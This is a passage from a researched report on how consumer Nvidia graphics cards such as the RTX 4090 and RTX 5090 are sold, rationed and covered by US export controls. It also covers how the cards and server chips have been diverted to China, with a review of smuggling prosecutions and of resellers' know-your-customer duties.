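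The press also reported the 700,000 as 25% of all graphics cards shipped. That would put the total at 2.8 million, but the same firm's recent estimates are above 11 million a quarter, so the percentage probably refers only to the more expensive cards. PC Gamer's *Cryptominers grabbed 25% of all GPUs at the start of 2021* said the estimate covered professional mining farms and warned that it rested on some big assumptions about how people bought and used cards. The estimate suggests that miners bought hundreds of thousands of cards, but it should not be treated as a count.

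Farms probably could not have bought on that scale through shops with limits like these. Best Buy's August 2021 sale involved about 17,000 cards nationwide, according to a leaked stock list that Digital Trends published. Miners would have had to buy every card in 41 such sales to reach 700,000. At Micro Center's limit of one card every 30 days, they would have needed more than 230,000 people each buying a card a month for three months. Many farms were in countries where shops had different rules, but even there, a business that wants thousands of identical cards has good reason to avoid shops.

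A mining farm could buy by the pallet from a distributor or board partner. Retail limits did not apply to these sales, and every pallet sold to a farm left fewer cards for shops to ration. There is no good public count of these sales, so nobody outside the trade can say how many of the 700,000 cards were sold this way. Distributors had a clear incentive to sell to farms, because they could sell a pallet to one customer with one invoice, and in a shortage that customer might well offer more than a shop would.

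Card prices don't show how much the retail limits helped. The average eBay price of current Nvidia and AMD cards fell by 8% between May and June 2021, while several shops were enforcing limits. But China was cracking down on mining at the same time, and the board partner ASRock attributed falling card prices to the drop in miners' demand. Newegg stopped holding Shuffles after 22 February 2022, and Tom's Hardware's *Newegg Says Curiously Dormant Shuffle Will Return* suggested that better supply and weaker demand from miners might be among the reasons. The shortage probably eased mainly because of such changes in supply and demand. The limits could only affect which customers bought the cards that reached the shops.

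Even the strictest of these systems did not track cards after the sale. Micro Center's published rules did not require buyers to state what the card was for, and its no-export form came five years later. Its record of an RTX 3080 sale in August 2021 would not have shown whether the buyer played games on the card, mined Ether with it or mailed it to someone else.

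## 2022–2024: US export rules reach the RTX 4090

Nvidia's RTX 4090 went on sale on 12 October 2022, five days after the United States announced its first broad controls on AI chips. Those controls did not cover the card until a year later, when the government changed its test for which chips to control.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, decides which goods need an export licence. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required licences to export fast computing chips, and computers containing them, to China. BIS argued that China's armed forces were using such chips to design weapons and speed up military planning.

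The 2022 rule required a licence to export a chip to China only if the chip scored at least 4,800 on the measure now called total processing performance (TPP) and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100, a data-centre chip, met both conditions, with a score of 4,992 and links of exactly 600 gigabytes per second. The RTX 4090 scored higher than the A100 but could only exchange data through a PCI Express slot, at about 64 gigabytes per second, so exporters could keep shipping it to China without a licence.

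The second condition made some sense because large training runs depend heavily on fast links, but it was easy to design around. Nvidia slowed the A100's links to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the slower chip in China as the A800. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the old test with a simpler one that did not depend on link speed. The new test took effect on 17 November 2023 and covered both the A800 and the RTX 4090.

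### Calculating TPP

The current definition is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which reprints the whole entry for these chips, number 3A090 on the US control list:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulate operations the chip can do per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and neural network computation consists largely of this step. Makers' datasheets already count each multiply-accumulate as two operations, so in practice TPP is the datasheet speed multiplied by the bit length, the number of binary digits in each number being multiplied. If a chip has several processing units, the exporter adds up their TPP scores.

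Chips can usually do twice as many operations per second on numbers half as long, and multiplying by the bit length cancels this out. In BIS's example, a chip scores 4,800 with either 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits. If a chip's scores differ between bit lengths, the highest one counts.

Nvidia's advertised speeds assume that the chip can skip half the multiplications because the numbers involved are zero. This technique, called sparsity, doubles the speed on paper. BIS doesn't count sparsity, so the speed it uses is half the advertised one.

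Nvidia lists the RTX 4090 at 1,321 trillion operations per second at 8 bits with sparsity. Halving that figure to remove the effect of sparsity, then multiplying by 8, gives a TPP of 5,284, about 10% over the threshold. Nvidia advertises 3,352 trillion operations per second for the RTX 5090, but at 4 bits, so half of that figure is multiplied by 4, giving a TPP of 6,704. The advertised figure rose by about 150% between the two cards, while TPP rose by only 27%.

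### The Chinese versions

Nvidia designed versions for China with a TPP just under 4,800. It announced the first, the RTX 4090 D, in late December 2023. This card has 14,592 processing cores, compared with the RTX 4090's 16,384, and the same advertised clock speed, which lowers its TPP to about 4,706. The RTX 5090 D followed in January 2025. It has all the RTX 5090's cores and memory, but Nvidia limited its AI speed to 2,375 trillion operations per second, for a TPP of 4,750.

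| Card | TPP | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 5,284 | 24 GB | 1,008 GB/s |
| RTX 4090 D | 4,706 | 24 GB | 1,008 GB/s |
| RTX 5090 | 6,704 | 32 GB | 1,792 GB/s |
| RTX 5090 D | 4,750 | 32 GB | 1,792 GB/s |
| RTX 5090 D v2 | 4,750 | 24 GB | 1,344 GB/s |

In spring 2025, TechPowerUp relayed Chinese trade reports that Nvidia had told board partners it was suspending supply of the RTX 5090 D. The reports linked this to a new US limit of 1,400 gigabytes per second on memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read its own memory. The entry for 3A090 has no such limit for processors, but BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, as it did that April for Nvidia's H20 data-centre chip. The next version, the RTX 5090 D v2, had a quarter less memory and a bandwidth of 1,344 gigabytes per second. That would fit the reported limit, though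 the evidence that the limit applied to gaming cards is second-hand.

*Second best not good enough, says China* (Peddie, 2026) reports that in May 2026 Chinese customs told card makers, without giving a reason, that it would not let the v2 into the country. Peddie considers the v2 unsuitable for serious AI work, which is hard to reconcile with the specifications in the table. The card has as much memory as an RTX 4090 and a third more bandwidth, and its TPP is only 10% lower, so if it is unsuitable for AI, the case for restricting the RTX 4090 is also weak.

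### Chips not designed or marketed for data centres

A data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 but below 4,800 still needs a licence under 3A090.a, the strictest part of the entry, if its performance density is at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, and BIS uses it to stop makers from replacing one large controlled chip with several small ones. The RTX 4090 D's chip measures about 609 square millimetres, so its density is about 7.7, and it would need a licence if it were a data-centre product.

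It is exempt because a note to the entry excludes any chip that is not designed or marketed for data centres and has a TPP below 4,800. Nvidia could therefore design its cards for China around that one limit. The RTX 5080, with a TPP of about 3,600, needs no special version for the same reason.

The exemption depends on how the maker designs and markets the chip, not on how the buyer uses it. T0@st mentions RTX 5090 Ds with blower coolers, which push hot air out of the back of the case so that several cards can sit side by side. The makers intended these cards for AI workstations, which are not data centres, but a buyer can also fill a data-centre rack with them.

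The 4,800 threshold still applies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) changed only some dates in the entry. The official summary of the bureau's latest rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), mentions no change to the threshold.

### NAC and ACA

The RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 are above 4,800, so the exemption does not cover them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) still treats them more leniently than data-centre chips, through two licence exceptions that let exporters ship without a licence on certain conditions. The first, Notified Advanced Computing (NAC), dates from the 2023 rule. In April 2024 BIS moved the cases that need no notice into a separate exception, Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA), as the Census Bureau told exporters in *Update to License Code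 C68 (NAC) (NO notification required)*. BIS's *Part 740*, which covers licence exceptions, sets out the terms as they stood in December 2025.

| | NAC | ACA |
|---|---|---|
| Where the card may go | China, Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo, and companies with headquarters there, wherever the company receives the card | Any other destination; also from one user to another inside China or Macau |
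| Written purchase order | Required | Required |
| Notice to BIS | At least 25 days before the first shipment | None |

Under the NAC licence exception, the exporter or re-exporter has to send BIS a notice giving the card's total processing performance, performance density and memory bandwidth, and showing how the maker markets it. They also have to say whether the cards will go into a computing cluster and, if so, how powerful the cluster will be. BIS then has 25 days to confirm the exception or require a licence application. One notice can cover repeated shipments of the same card to the same end user, up to a stated quantity and value.

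NAC is of little use for retail trade, although on paper it lets a seller send RTX 5090s to a Chinese gamer with a few weeks' notice. The Bureau of Industry and Security's instructions for exporters, *License exceptions*, limit each notice to one end user and bar distributors from being a party to it. A board partner that wanted to supply Chinese shops would need to know who was going to buy each card and file a separate notice for each buyer. This is probably a large part of why Nvidia made special cards for China.

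Neither exception overrides the embargoes on countries such as Iran, or the separate rules about particular users and uses, which now cover remote access. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary of the November 2026 rule, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that supplies more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. About 1,800 RTX 5090s would reach that figure.

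NAC and ACA are probably both still in effect. BIS was still posting NAC instructions in August 2026. The November rule amended the chapter that contains the two exceptions and removed several other exceptions. Those came from the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide chip licensing plan that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and BIS never enforced. NAC and ACA are older than that plan, but an exporter would want to check the amended text before relying on either.

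An exporter that cannot use NAC has to apply for a licence. Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumed it would refuse applications for China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for direct exports from the United States to users in China of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The RTX 5090 is far below both limits. But the conditions suit a chip maker with a few large customers. For example, an independent American laboratory has to test samples from every shipment, and exports of the product to China cannot exceed half of what the maker ships to American customers. BIS still presumes it will refuse applications for cards that reach China from a third country.

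### From a shop in California to Shenzhen

Export rules apply when goods cross a border. Law firm Wiley notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS has long counted the physical shipment of hardware out of the United States as an export. Selling a card over the counter in San Jose is not an export. The regulations also cover "transfers (in-country)", but the term means a change of user or use inside a foreign country, not a sale within the United States.

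The shop therefore needs no licence to sell RTX 5090s, however many it sells. The buyer's nationality does not make the sale an export, so a Chinese student in San Jose can buy a card for a gaming PC as freely as anyone else.

Suppose a man buys one card from a shop in San Jose for $7,000 and mails it to a dealer in Osaka, who sends it on to a customer in Shenzhen. The shop's sale is lawful if the shop doesn't know about the plan.

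Mailing the card to Japan makes the buyer an exporter. Exports of the card to Japan need no licence, and he has broken no law if he believes that the dealer sells to Japanese gamers. Because the parcel is worth more than $2,500, he has to file an electronic export declaration that names the recipient and gives Japan as the destination. This declaration is the first official record of the card leaving the country.

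The dealer's shipment of the card from Osaka to Shenzhen is a re-export, meaning a shipment of controlled goods from one foreign country to another. The card was probably built in Asia, but it is still subject to US rules in Osaka because the United States claims authority over advanced chips made anywhere with American technology. The dealer needs either a licence, which BIS would refuse by default, or a NAC notice that BIS has confirmed. If the dealer ships the card without either, only the dealer breaks US law in this version of the example.

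Suppose the buyer and the dealer had agreed from the start to send the card to Shenzhen. US law treats goods that pass through a country as exports to their final destination, so the buyer breaks the law when he mails the card from California. His export declaration is also false, which is a separate offence. The dealer is still liable for sending the card on to Shenzhen.

A shop is not allowed to sell an RTX 4090 to a buyer who tells the clerk that the card is going to Shenzhen. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) states that nobody may proceed with a transaction knowing that a violation is about to occur. Knowledge includes being aware that a violation is very likely.

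The receipt, the parcel and the customs form could be identical in all three versions. The versions differ only in what the people involved knew, which a till does not record. A shop that asks its customers no questions will seldom learn anything that obliges it to refuse a sale. BIS warns sellers not to "self-blind", but an investigator would have to show that a shop had avoided finding out, which is harder than showing that it shipped a box to China.

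An American online shop that itself ships a card to a buyer in Shanghai is the exporter and has to deal with the licence. A tourist who packs an RTX 5090 for a flight there is also an exporter. US rules have an exception for personal baggage, but Part 740 does not list it among the few available for these chips. A traveller is also unlikely to have filed a NAC notice 25 days before the flight.

The destination also matters, because BIS has long required licences for China and other countries it considers risky, such as Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates. Singapore or Malaysia could have replaced Japan in this example until November 2026, when BIS added both, along with Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, because of the risk of diversion. Even so, ACA covers gaming cards sent to any country outside the embargoed group. If the November amendments did not change its wording, the buyer could still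 post his RTX 5090 to an independent dealer in Singapore without a licence or a notice, as long as he had a written purchase order and no reason to expect the card to leave Singapore.

### The market in autumn 2023

BIS announced the new rule on 17 October 2023, a month before it took effect. On 23 October it told Nvidia to stop unlicensed shipments of the affected data-centre chips immediately, but it kept the original date for the RTX 4090. Until then, anyone with RTX 4090s in a warehouse in Hong Kong or Los Angeles could still legally ship them to mainland China, and had a strong reason to do so quickly.

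The hardware press reported, partly from leaks, that suppliers hurried stock to China before the deadline. It also reported that some Chinese shops took down their listings for the card while others asked well above its list price of 12,999 yuan. These reports fit the incentives, but they are weak evidence of how many cards moved or what buyers paid. A card may not sell at its asking price, and a shop may remove a listing because it has sold out or expects a better price later.

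A similar episode occurred in 2025, when Nvidia suspended supply of the RTX 5090 D. A member of the Chinese hardware forum Chiphell wrote that the notice did not prohibit sales, but that board partners told their agents to stop selling because they had few cards and needed some for warranty replacements. The poster suspected that board partners and their dealers might also hold cards back to sell at a higher price. T0@st, who translated the post, could not confirm it.

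The month's delay also made later purchases in China hard to interpret. A Reuters investigation found that at least ten Chinese organisations, including universities and research institutes, acquired servers with restricted Nvidia chips between 20 November 2023 and 28 February 2024 (AleksandarK, *China Circumvents US Restrictions, Still Acquiring NVIDIA GPUs*, TechPowerUp). The servers came from makers such as Dell, Gigabyte and Supermicro. Dell replied that it had seen no sign of its servers with restricted chips going to China and would drop any reseller it found breaking the rules.

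Buying and selling these chips is legal in China, and the ones in the servers may have entered the country before 17 November. If so, shipping them did not necessarily break the export rules. The purchase dates don't show when the servers arrived, because a reseller could have imported a server in October and sold it in February. To find out, an investigator would need the servers' serial numbers and the maker's record of when and where it shipped each one.

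## 2023–2026: where controlled cards left the sales channel

Restricted Nvidia hardware kept reaching China after November 2023. The public evidence of how it got there is photographs, interviews, a shop listing and a few criminal cases. Most of the criminal cases concern servers with data-centre chips. The evidence on gaming cards is less formal and rarely establishes which firm let them leave the sales channel.

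### Five pallets of RTX 5090s

In autumn 2025, a picture of five pallets of new MSI RTX 5090s, apparently in China, circulated on Reddit. As heise online noted, MSI did not deny that the picture was genuine. MSI said that it does not officially sell the card in China and that no RTX 5090 found there had come from its authorised distribution channels.

Nobody published a count of the cards. A boxed RTX 5090 takes up roughly 15 litres and a pallet stacked to chest height holds about 1,500 litres, so five full pallets would hold around 500 cards. A broker who bought them in shops at one card per customer would have needed 500 customers and would probably have ended up with a mixture of brands, so a single wholesale purchase is much more likely.

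MSI's answer doesn't explain how the importer got the cards. MSI built them, so unless someone stole them, it must have first sold them to one of its own customers. Perhaps an authorised distributor in another country sold 500 cards to a trading company, which shipped them to Shenzhen. The cards would have left the authorised channel when the trading company bought them. MSI could truthfully say that the importer was not one of its distributors, even though one of its distributors would have supplied the importer.

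MSI is better placed than anyone to find out. If it records which serial numbers go into which carton, it could identify the distributor from a few boxes from China, and the distributor's invoice would name the next buyer. The statement that heise online quoted doesn't mention such a check. MSI may have made one privately, since it has little commercial reason to embarrass a distributor in public.

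### Stripped and rebuilt cards

The hardware-review outlet Gamers Nexus went to Asia to look for the trade in person. Its report *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET*, first released as a video in August 2025, draws on more than 12 hours of interviews. The reporters met middlemen who connect buyers with suppliers, people who use the chips, and shops that repair them.

They also spoke to a Chinese national living in the United States who bought graphics cards, stripped them and shipped the GPUs to companies in China. One of the outlet's viewers met a smuggler who drove around several western states with a GPU testing rig in a Toyota Prius. The rig suggests that he was buying second-hand, since a sealed card from a shop comes with a warranty and hardly needs testing. If so, those cards had left the sales channel lawfully when their first owners bought them, and no shop or distributor was involved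 afterwards.

Stripping a card means taking the GPU chip off the circuit board. The chip and its mounting are only a few centimetres across, so a suitcase that would hold a dozen boxed cards can hold hundreds of chips. The board partner's serial number is on the board and the box, both of which the smuggler can throw away. A shop that had scanned the number would still have an accurate record of its sale, but investigators in China would find nothing to match with that record.

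Repair shops in China can move the graphics chip from an old board to a new one. A technician heats the old board until the solder melts, lifts the chip off, replaces the balls of solder underneath it ("reballing"), and solders it to the new board. The old board doesn't have to work as long as the chip does. A broken RTX 4090 that an American gamer sells for parts could therefore end up as a working AI card in Shenzhen.

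Some of the shops Gamers Nexus visited also add memory to the cards. An RTX 4090 has twelve memory chips of 2 gigabytes each, and a board with room for twelve more brings the total to 48 gigabytes. At two bytes per parameter, the modified card can hold a model of about 21 billion parameters with some memory to spare, compared with about 10 billion for the original. The outlet describes these businesses as ordinary repair shops that sometimes receive export-controlled GPUs, and the work is legal in China.

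Demand for rebuilt cards seems to be growing. According to *China Fails To Stop Tech Firms From Using NVIDIA Chips* (Mujtaba, 2026), several traders told the Financial Times that Chinese customers were buying a wider range of Nvidia hardware, including gaming processors they could modify for AI work. The traders linked this to a general shortage, so the customers may well have preferred data-centre chips if they could get them.

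Gamers Nexus puts the black market in high-end AI GPUs at billions of dollars a year, a figure that is not specific to gaming cards. The reporters had each source introduce them to the next, which is a good way to trace a route from smuggler to user but not to measure the volume of trade along it.

### The JD listing and prices in China

In May 2026 a storefront on JD, one of China's largest online retailers, offered an RTX 5090 with a blower cooler for 35,999 yuan. The storefront belonged to an outside seller that had previously offered RTX 4090s after the export ban on that card, according to a well-known leaker quoted in TweakTown's *Popular Chinese retailer JD briefly listed banned RTX 5090*. The storefront's name included the words "JD Self-Operated", which made the listing look like an official sale. The listing disappeared after people began discussing it on X.

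The United States had just cleared ten Chinese companies, including JD, to buy Nvidia's H200 data-centre chip, but the approval did not cover the RTX 5090. Some readers nevertheless took the listing as a sign that the card was now legal to sell in China. In the same month, Chinese customs reportedly stopped admitting the RTX 5090 D v2, leaving buyers with one fewer legal alternative.

The listing is evidence that someone in China was willing to offer the card openly, but it doesn't show where the card came from. The blower cooler is a possible clue, because a repair shop can fit one to a chip taken from an ordinary gaming card, but a factory could also have built the card that way. It is also unclear how many cards the seller had or whether it sold any.

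At about 7 yuan to the dollar, the asking price was $5,100. TweakTown gave the US price of a Gigabyte RTX 5090 that week as $3,800, so the gap was about $1,300, or 35%. Chinese retail prices normally include 13% value-added tax, while US prices exclude sales tax. A seller who paid the Chinese tax would have kept about $4,550, which reduces the gap to $750 before shipping and the middlemen's share.

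A smuggler who bought one card at a time in American shops would not have made much on each. Someone who could still get cards near the $1,999 launch price would have made more than $3,000 per card. The margin is larger for people who buy closer to the factory, which is one more reason to suspect that wholesale buyers supply much of the market.

Smugglers have a much stronger incentive to move larger hardware because of its price. Chinese traders told the Financial Times that the price of a DGX B300, an Nvidia server with eight data-centre chips, had risen from 4 million yuan to more than 8 million in six months.

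| Hardware | Price in China | In dollars, at 7 yuan | Price in the United States | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090, JD listing, May 2026 | 35,999 yuan | $5,100 | $3,800 | 1.4 |
| RTX PRO 6000 workstation card, June 2026 | 130,000 yuan | $18,600 | up to $13,250 | 1.4 |
| DGX B300 server, June 2026 | 8,000,000 yuan | $1.1 million | $400,000 | 2.9 |

One server sold in China for about $700,000 more than it cost in the United States. At the prices in the table, a smuggler would have had to sell more than 500 RTX 5090s to make as much.

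These prices are rough. The same JD storefront listed the desktop version of the RTX PRO 6000 at 76,999 yuan in May, while Mujtaba put the card's price at 130,000 yuan in June. Either the price rose by two-thirds in a month or at least one of the figures was unusual. American prices also moved quickly, and by October the RTX 5090 usually cost more than $7,000 in the United States. Buying one there and selling it in China at the May price would have lost nearly $2,000. The trade from American shops could have continued only if the Chinese price had also risen or the smugglers had a cheaper source.

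### ALX Solutions

In August 2025 federal authorities in Los Angeles arrested Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, two Chinese nationals, and accused them of using ALX Solutions, a company in El Monte, California, to export tens of millions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China without a licence. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint* says the alleged exports ran from October 2022 to July 2025. Neither defendant had entered a plea when the department announced the arrests, and the charges are unproven.

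The complaint describes one of the chips as the most powerful GPU on the market, designed specifically for AI, which fits a data-centre chip rather than a gaming card. Investigators found at least 21 shipments to freight forwarders (companies that arrange transport for other people's goods) in Singapore and Malaysia. None of the firms that supposedly received the goods had paid for them. The payments came from companies in Hong Kong and China and included one of $1 million in January 2024.

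ALX was a reseller, but the Justice Department did not name ALX's suppliers in its announcement, so it is unclear whether they were distributors, shops or other resellers. They could have found some red flags, since ALX was founded shortly after the first chip controls and PC Gamer described it as a three-person outfit. A supplier that received a large order from ALX had good reason to ask who the customers were.

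The mismatch between shipments and payments is stronger evidence, but a supplier could not have seen it. The supplier would have known about ALX's payment to it, but ALX's bank knew who had paid ALX, and the customs declarations listed the freight forwarders. Investigators had to combine the bank and customs records, and by then the shipments had left.

### EarthMade Computer

On 1 October 2026 federal agents arrested Greg Lui, who owns EarthMade Computer, a reseller in City of Industry, near Los Angeles. A grand jury had indicted him two days earlier on charges of smuggling more than $300 million of servers to China, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). The three counts are conspiracy to violate export law, smuggling and conspiracy to launder money, and no court has ruled on them.

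Prosecutors say that in 2023 and 2024 EarthMade bought servers from American manufacturers and gave the manufacturers false documents about who would use the servers and where. They say it then shipped the servers to countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, to which exports needed no licence at the time, and the servers went on to China. IANS's *US man charged in $300 million China tech case* (2026) also reports an allegation that Lui knew the real end users were in China, which prosecutors will probably need to prove.

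*San Gabriel Man Charged in $300M China Smuggling Case* (2026) recounts one order detailed in the indictment. In January 2024 Lui allegedly ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million and had them shipped from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. The packing list carried a warning that the servers contained GPUs that required a licence for export to China. In March an alleged accomplice told a Malaysian official by email that the servers had gone on to a buyer in China. If the email is genuine, the Malaysian government had written evidence of the diversion two and a half years before the arrest.

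Each of those servers cost about $281,000, a typical price for a machine with eight H100 data-centre chips. At that price, $300 million would buy about 1,070 servers. Eight RTX 4090s would have cost about $13,000 at list price, so the 27 servers are very unlikely to have held gaming cards.

*RTX 5090 and RTX 4090 GPUs named in alleged $300 million NVIDIA* (Connor, 2026) connects the case with gaming cards. Lui could not have shipped RTX 5090s in 2023 or 2024 because the card was not yet on sale. The indictment may mention it for another reason, such as in a list of chips that need a licence. The RTX 4090 was on sale throughout the alleged scheme, and EarthMade could have shipped some in other orders. But neither the Justice Department's summary of the charges nor the IANS report describes a shipment of gaming cards, so the case is weak evidence about how those cards reach China.

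The EarthMade case is better evidence about resellers than the ALX case. Kovar (2026), in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, found that EarthMade's website offered many servers based on Supermicro hardware, one Dell server and several Nvidia products. A manufacturer that looked up EarthMade, unlike one that looked up ALX, would have found a real company with a plausible reason to order servers.

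### What a reseller's customer check is worth

A manufacturer that sells through a reseller usually relies on it to identify the end user. This saves work if the reseller is honest, since it has dealt with the customer. If the reseller is part of a smuggling scheme, the check is useless because the smuggler fills in the end-use declaration. A neat declaration may even do harm by giving the manufacturer a reason to stop asking questions.

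Between January and October 2024, EarthMade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies, according to the indictment. Shipping companies rarely buy servers for themselves, so an honest reseller would have asked whose money it was. EarthMade would have been the only seller able to notice this warning sign, because the manufacturers would only have seen EarthMade's own payments to them.

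In another case, the suppliers' questions seem to have stopped a sale. In October 2023 a buyer ordered 750 servers from a Californian hardware company, supposedly for a firm in Thailand. Six hundred of them contained a controlled chip. The U.S. Department of Justice alleges that the buyer signed a certification that the servers were not going to China, and in January 2024 paid more than $20 million towards the order.

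The hardware company had a signed certification but had also scheduled a compliance review. When the buyer asked it to copy two other men into the emails about the review, the company noticed that one of them ran a business in China. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, it also found it "odd" that nobody from the Thai firm was on the list. In February the chip maker began trying to verify the end user itself. Its suspicions delayed the order, and the buyer got its money back, according to CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*.

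The suppliers' own attempt to verify the Thai customer was the useful step here. They were also lucky, since a more careful buyer would not have introduced his Chinese contact by email. And the refusal may have cost them little, because data-centre chips were scarce in early 2024. Nvidia later tightened its checks on buyers, but nobody will spend days checking the buyer of a $4,000 gaming card, as a chip maker can for a $100 million order. An order for 500 cards, at $2 million, might justify a phone call to the end user.

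### Other server cases

Most of the other prosecutions also involve a company that bought hardware and misled its supplier or the authorities about where the hardware was going. Alan Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, they and others had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025.

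The Wire China traced one of Hsu's orders through court documents. On 15 January 2025 Fortune Global, a firm that regulatory filings linked to a Chinese company, wired Hao Global $1.5 million. Two days later Hsu paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit on a $55.6 million order for 2,400 chips. Lenovo could see Hao Global's payment but not the earlier transfer, just as EarthMade's suppliers could not see the payments from Malaysia.

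In Florida, prosecutors say a Tampa company named Janford Realtor posed as the buyer of chips bound for China. The company had never completed a property deal, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). A supplier could have seen from its name that it was an unlikely buyer of AI chips. The group allegedly got the hardware through an electronics reseller in Alabama and exported 400 A100 chips before the U.S. Department of Justice (2025) announced four arrests that November.

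In the largest case, prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought $2.5 billion of servers from Super Micro as a front for buyers in China. About $510 million worth went to China within a few weeks, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. This case differs from the others because two of the three defendants worked for the manufacturer. One, co-founder Wally Liaw, denies the charges, and the other, a former general manager of its Taiwanese business, is still at large. Constantin (2026) reported in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that the third defendant, a broker, pleaded guilty. Super Micro itself is not a defendant.

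Singapore has prosecuted three men for fraud rather than for breaking American export rules. Prosecutors told a court in March 2025 that the case involved more than $390 million of servers. They allege that two of the men falsely assured Dell and Super Micro that the servers would not go to unauthorised third parties, according to Chambers and Partners' *Singapore Fraud Prosecution Linked to Export Of Servers Allegedly Involving Nvidia Chips*. So the manufacturers had asked for end-use declarations, which were false if the charges are right.

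### Cases by exit point

The table places each case at the step where the hardware seems to have left the authorised channel.

| Exit point | Case | Hardware | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributor or its customer | MSI pallets | Perhaps 500 RTX 5090s | Inference from a photograph |
| Reseller | EarthMade | Over $300 million of servers | Indictment, September 2026 |
| Reseller | ALX Solutions | Tens of millions of dollars of GPUs | Complaint, August 2025 |
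| Reseller | Hao Global | At least $160 million of chips, including attempts | Guilty pleas, October 2025 |
| Reseller and sham end user | Janford Realtor | 400 A100s | Indictment, November 2025 |
| Business buyers in Singapore | Dell and Super Micro servers | Over $390 million of servers | Fraud charges, 2025 |
| Front company, allegedly with insiders' help | Super Micro | $2.5 billion of servers | One guilty plea, one denial, one fugitive |
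| Shop or second-hand buyer | Card stripper in the United States | Unknown number of gaming cards | Interview |
| Unknown | JD listing | RTX 5090s, number unknown | Listing, now gone |

Most of the cases in the table involve resellers and front companies, and none clearly involves a shop or a builder of gaming PCs. Shops may still matter, because the same amount of smuggling produces more evidence, and probably more prosecutions, when it goes through resellers. A reseller that buys servers usually has to tell the manufacturer who will use them, and if it lies, prosecutors can show a jury the signed false statement, whereas someone who buys an RTX 5090 in a shop has usually signed nothing.

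Prosecutors also have reason to choose cases by value. The five pallets of RTX 5090s would have cost about $2 million at May 2026 prices, less than 1% of the EarthMade total. Investigators with a year to spend will prefer the servers, and would be right to if the aim is to keep computing power out of China. But they would then bring few cases over gaming cards, so we would learn little about those cards from prosecutions even if smugglers were moving tens of thousands of them.

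American investigators can get bank records, search offices and seize phones in California. They have a much harder time tracing a pallet that goes from a factory in Asia to a distributor in Dubai and then to Shenzhen without entering the United States. This route is therefore probably underrepresented in prosecutions, and the MSI cards may have travelled that way.

Some large suspected cases take years to reach court, or never do. The New York Times investigated Megaspeed, a Singapore company with Chinese roots that had bought $2 billion of Nvidia's AI chips, and found suspected links to a network of shell companies. heise online reported in 2025 that American authorities were investigating but had reached no conclusion. Nvidia said it knew of no illegal activity. If prosecutors charge Megaspeed, the total value of the known cases will rise by more than half.

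Photographs overrepresent large shipments, because people post surprising sights such as five pallets and rarely photograph one card in a suitcase. Public listings overrepresent careless or confident sellers, and most traders probably sell through private chats and to regular customers.

The four cases with the largest dollar figures add up to about $3.35 billion over roughly three years, and three-quarters of that comes from the Super Micro case. This is broadly consistent with Gamers Nexus's estimate of billions of dollars a year, if investigators catch less than half of the trade. But the total includes attempted exports and servers that prosecutors have not shown reached China.

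No good public estimate counts gaming cards separately. If the whole trade is worth $2 billion a year and gaming cards sell for $5,000 each, a 5% share would be 20,000 cards a year and a 1% share would be 4,000. These cases offer little basis for choosing between the two numbers.

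## 2025–2026: know-your-customer duties and audits for distributors and resellers

In the EarthMade case and several others, manufacturers relied on a reseller to tell them who would use the hardware. US export law largely let them decide how much to check for themselves. Unlike a bank opening an account, a distributor selling graphics cards to another American business is not required to identify its customer first. Its main duty is to stop if it knows that a sale is part of an export violation, so the extent of that duty depends on how the law defines "know".

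### The legal meaning of knowledge

The Export Administration Regulations, which BIS enforces, define knowledge to include both certainty and awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen. Investigators can infer that awareness from evidence that a seller consciously disregarded facts it knew or deliberately avoided finding out.

The definition gives no percentage, so some cases are unclear. Suppose a distributor in Los Angeles sells 200 RTX 5090s to a local company, which ships them to China. The buyer never mentioned an export, but its email signature had a Shenzhen phone number, which the salesperson noticed and chose not to ask about. The phone number alone doesn't make a violation highly probable, but choosing not to ask could count as deliberate avoidance, especially if there were other warning signs.

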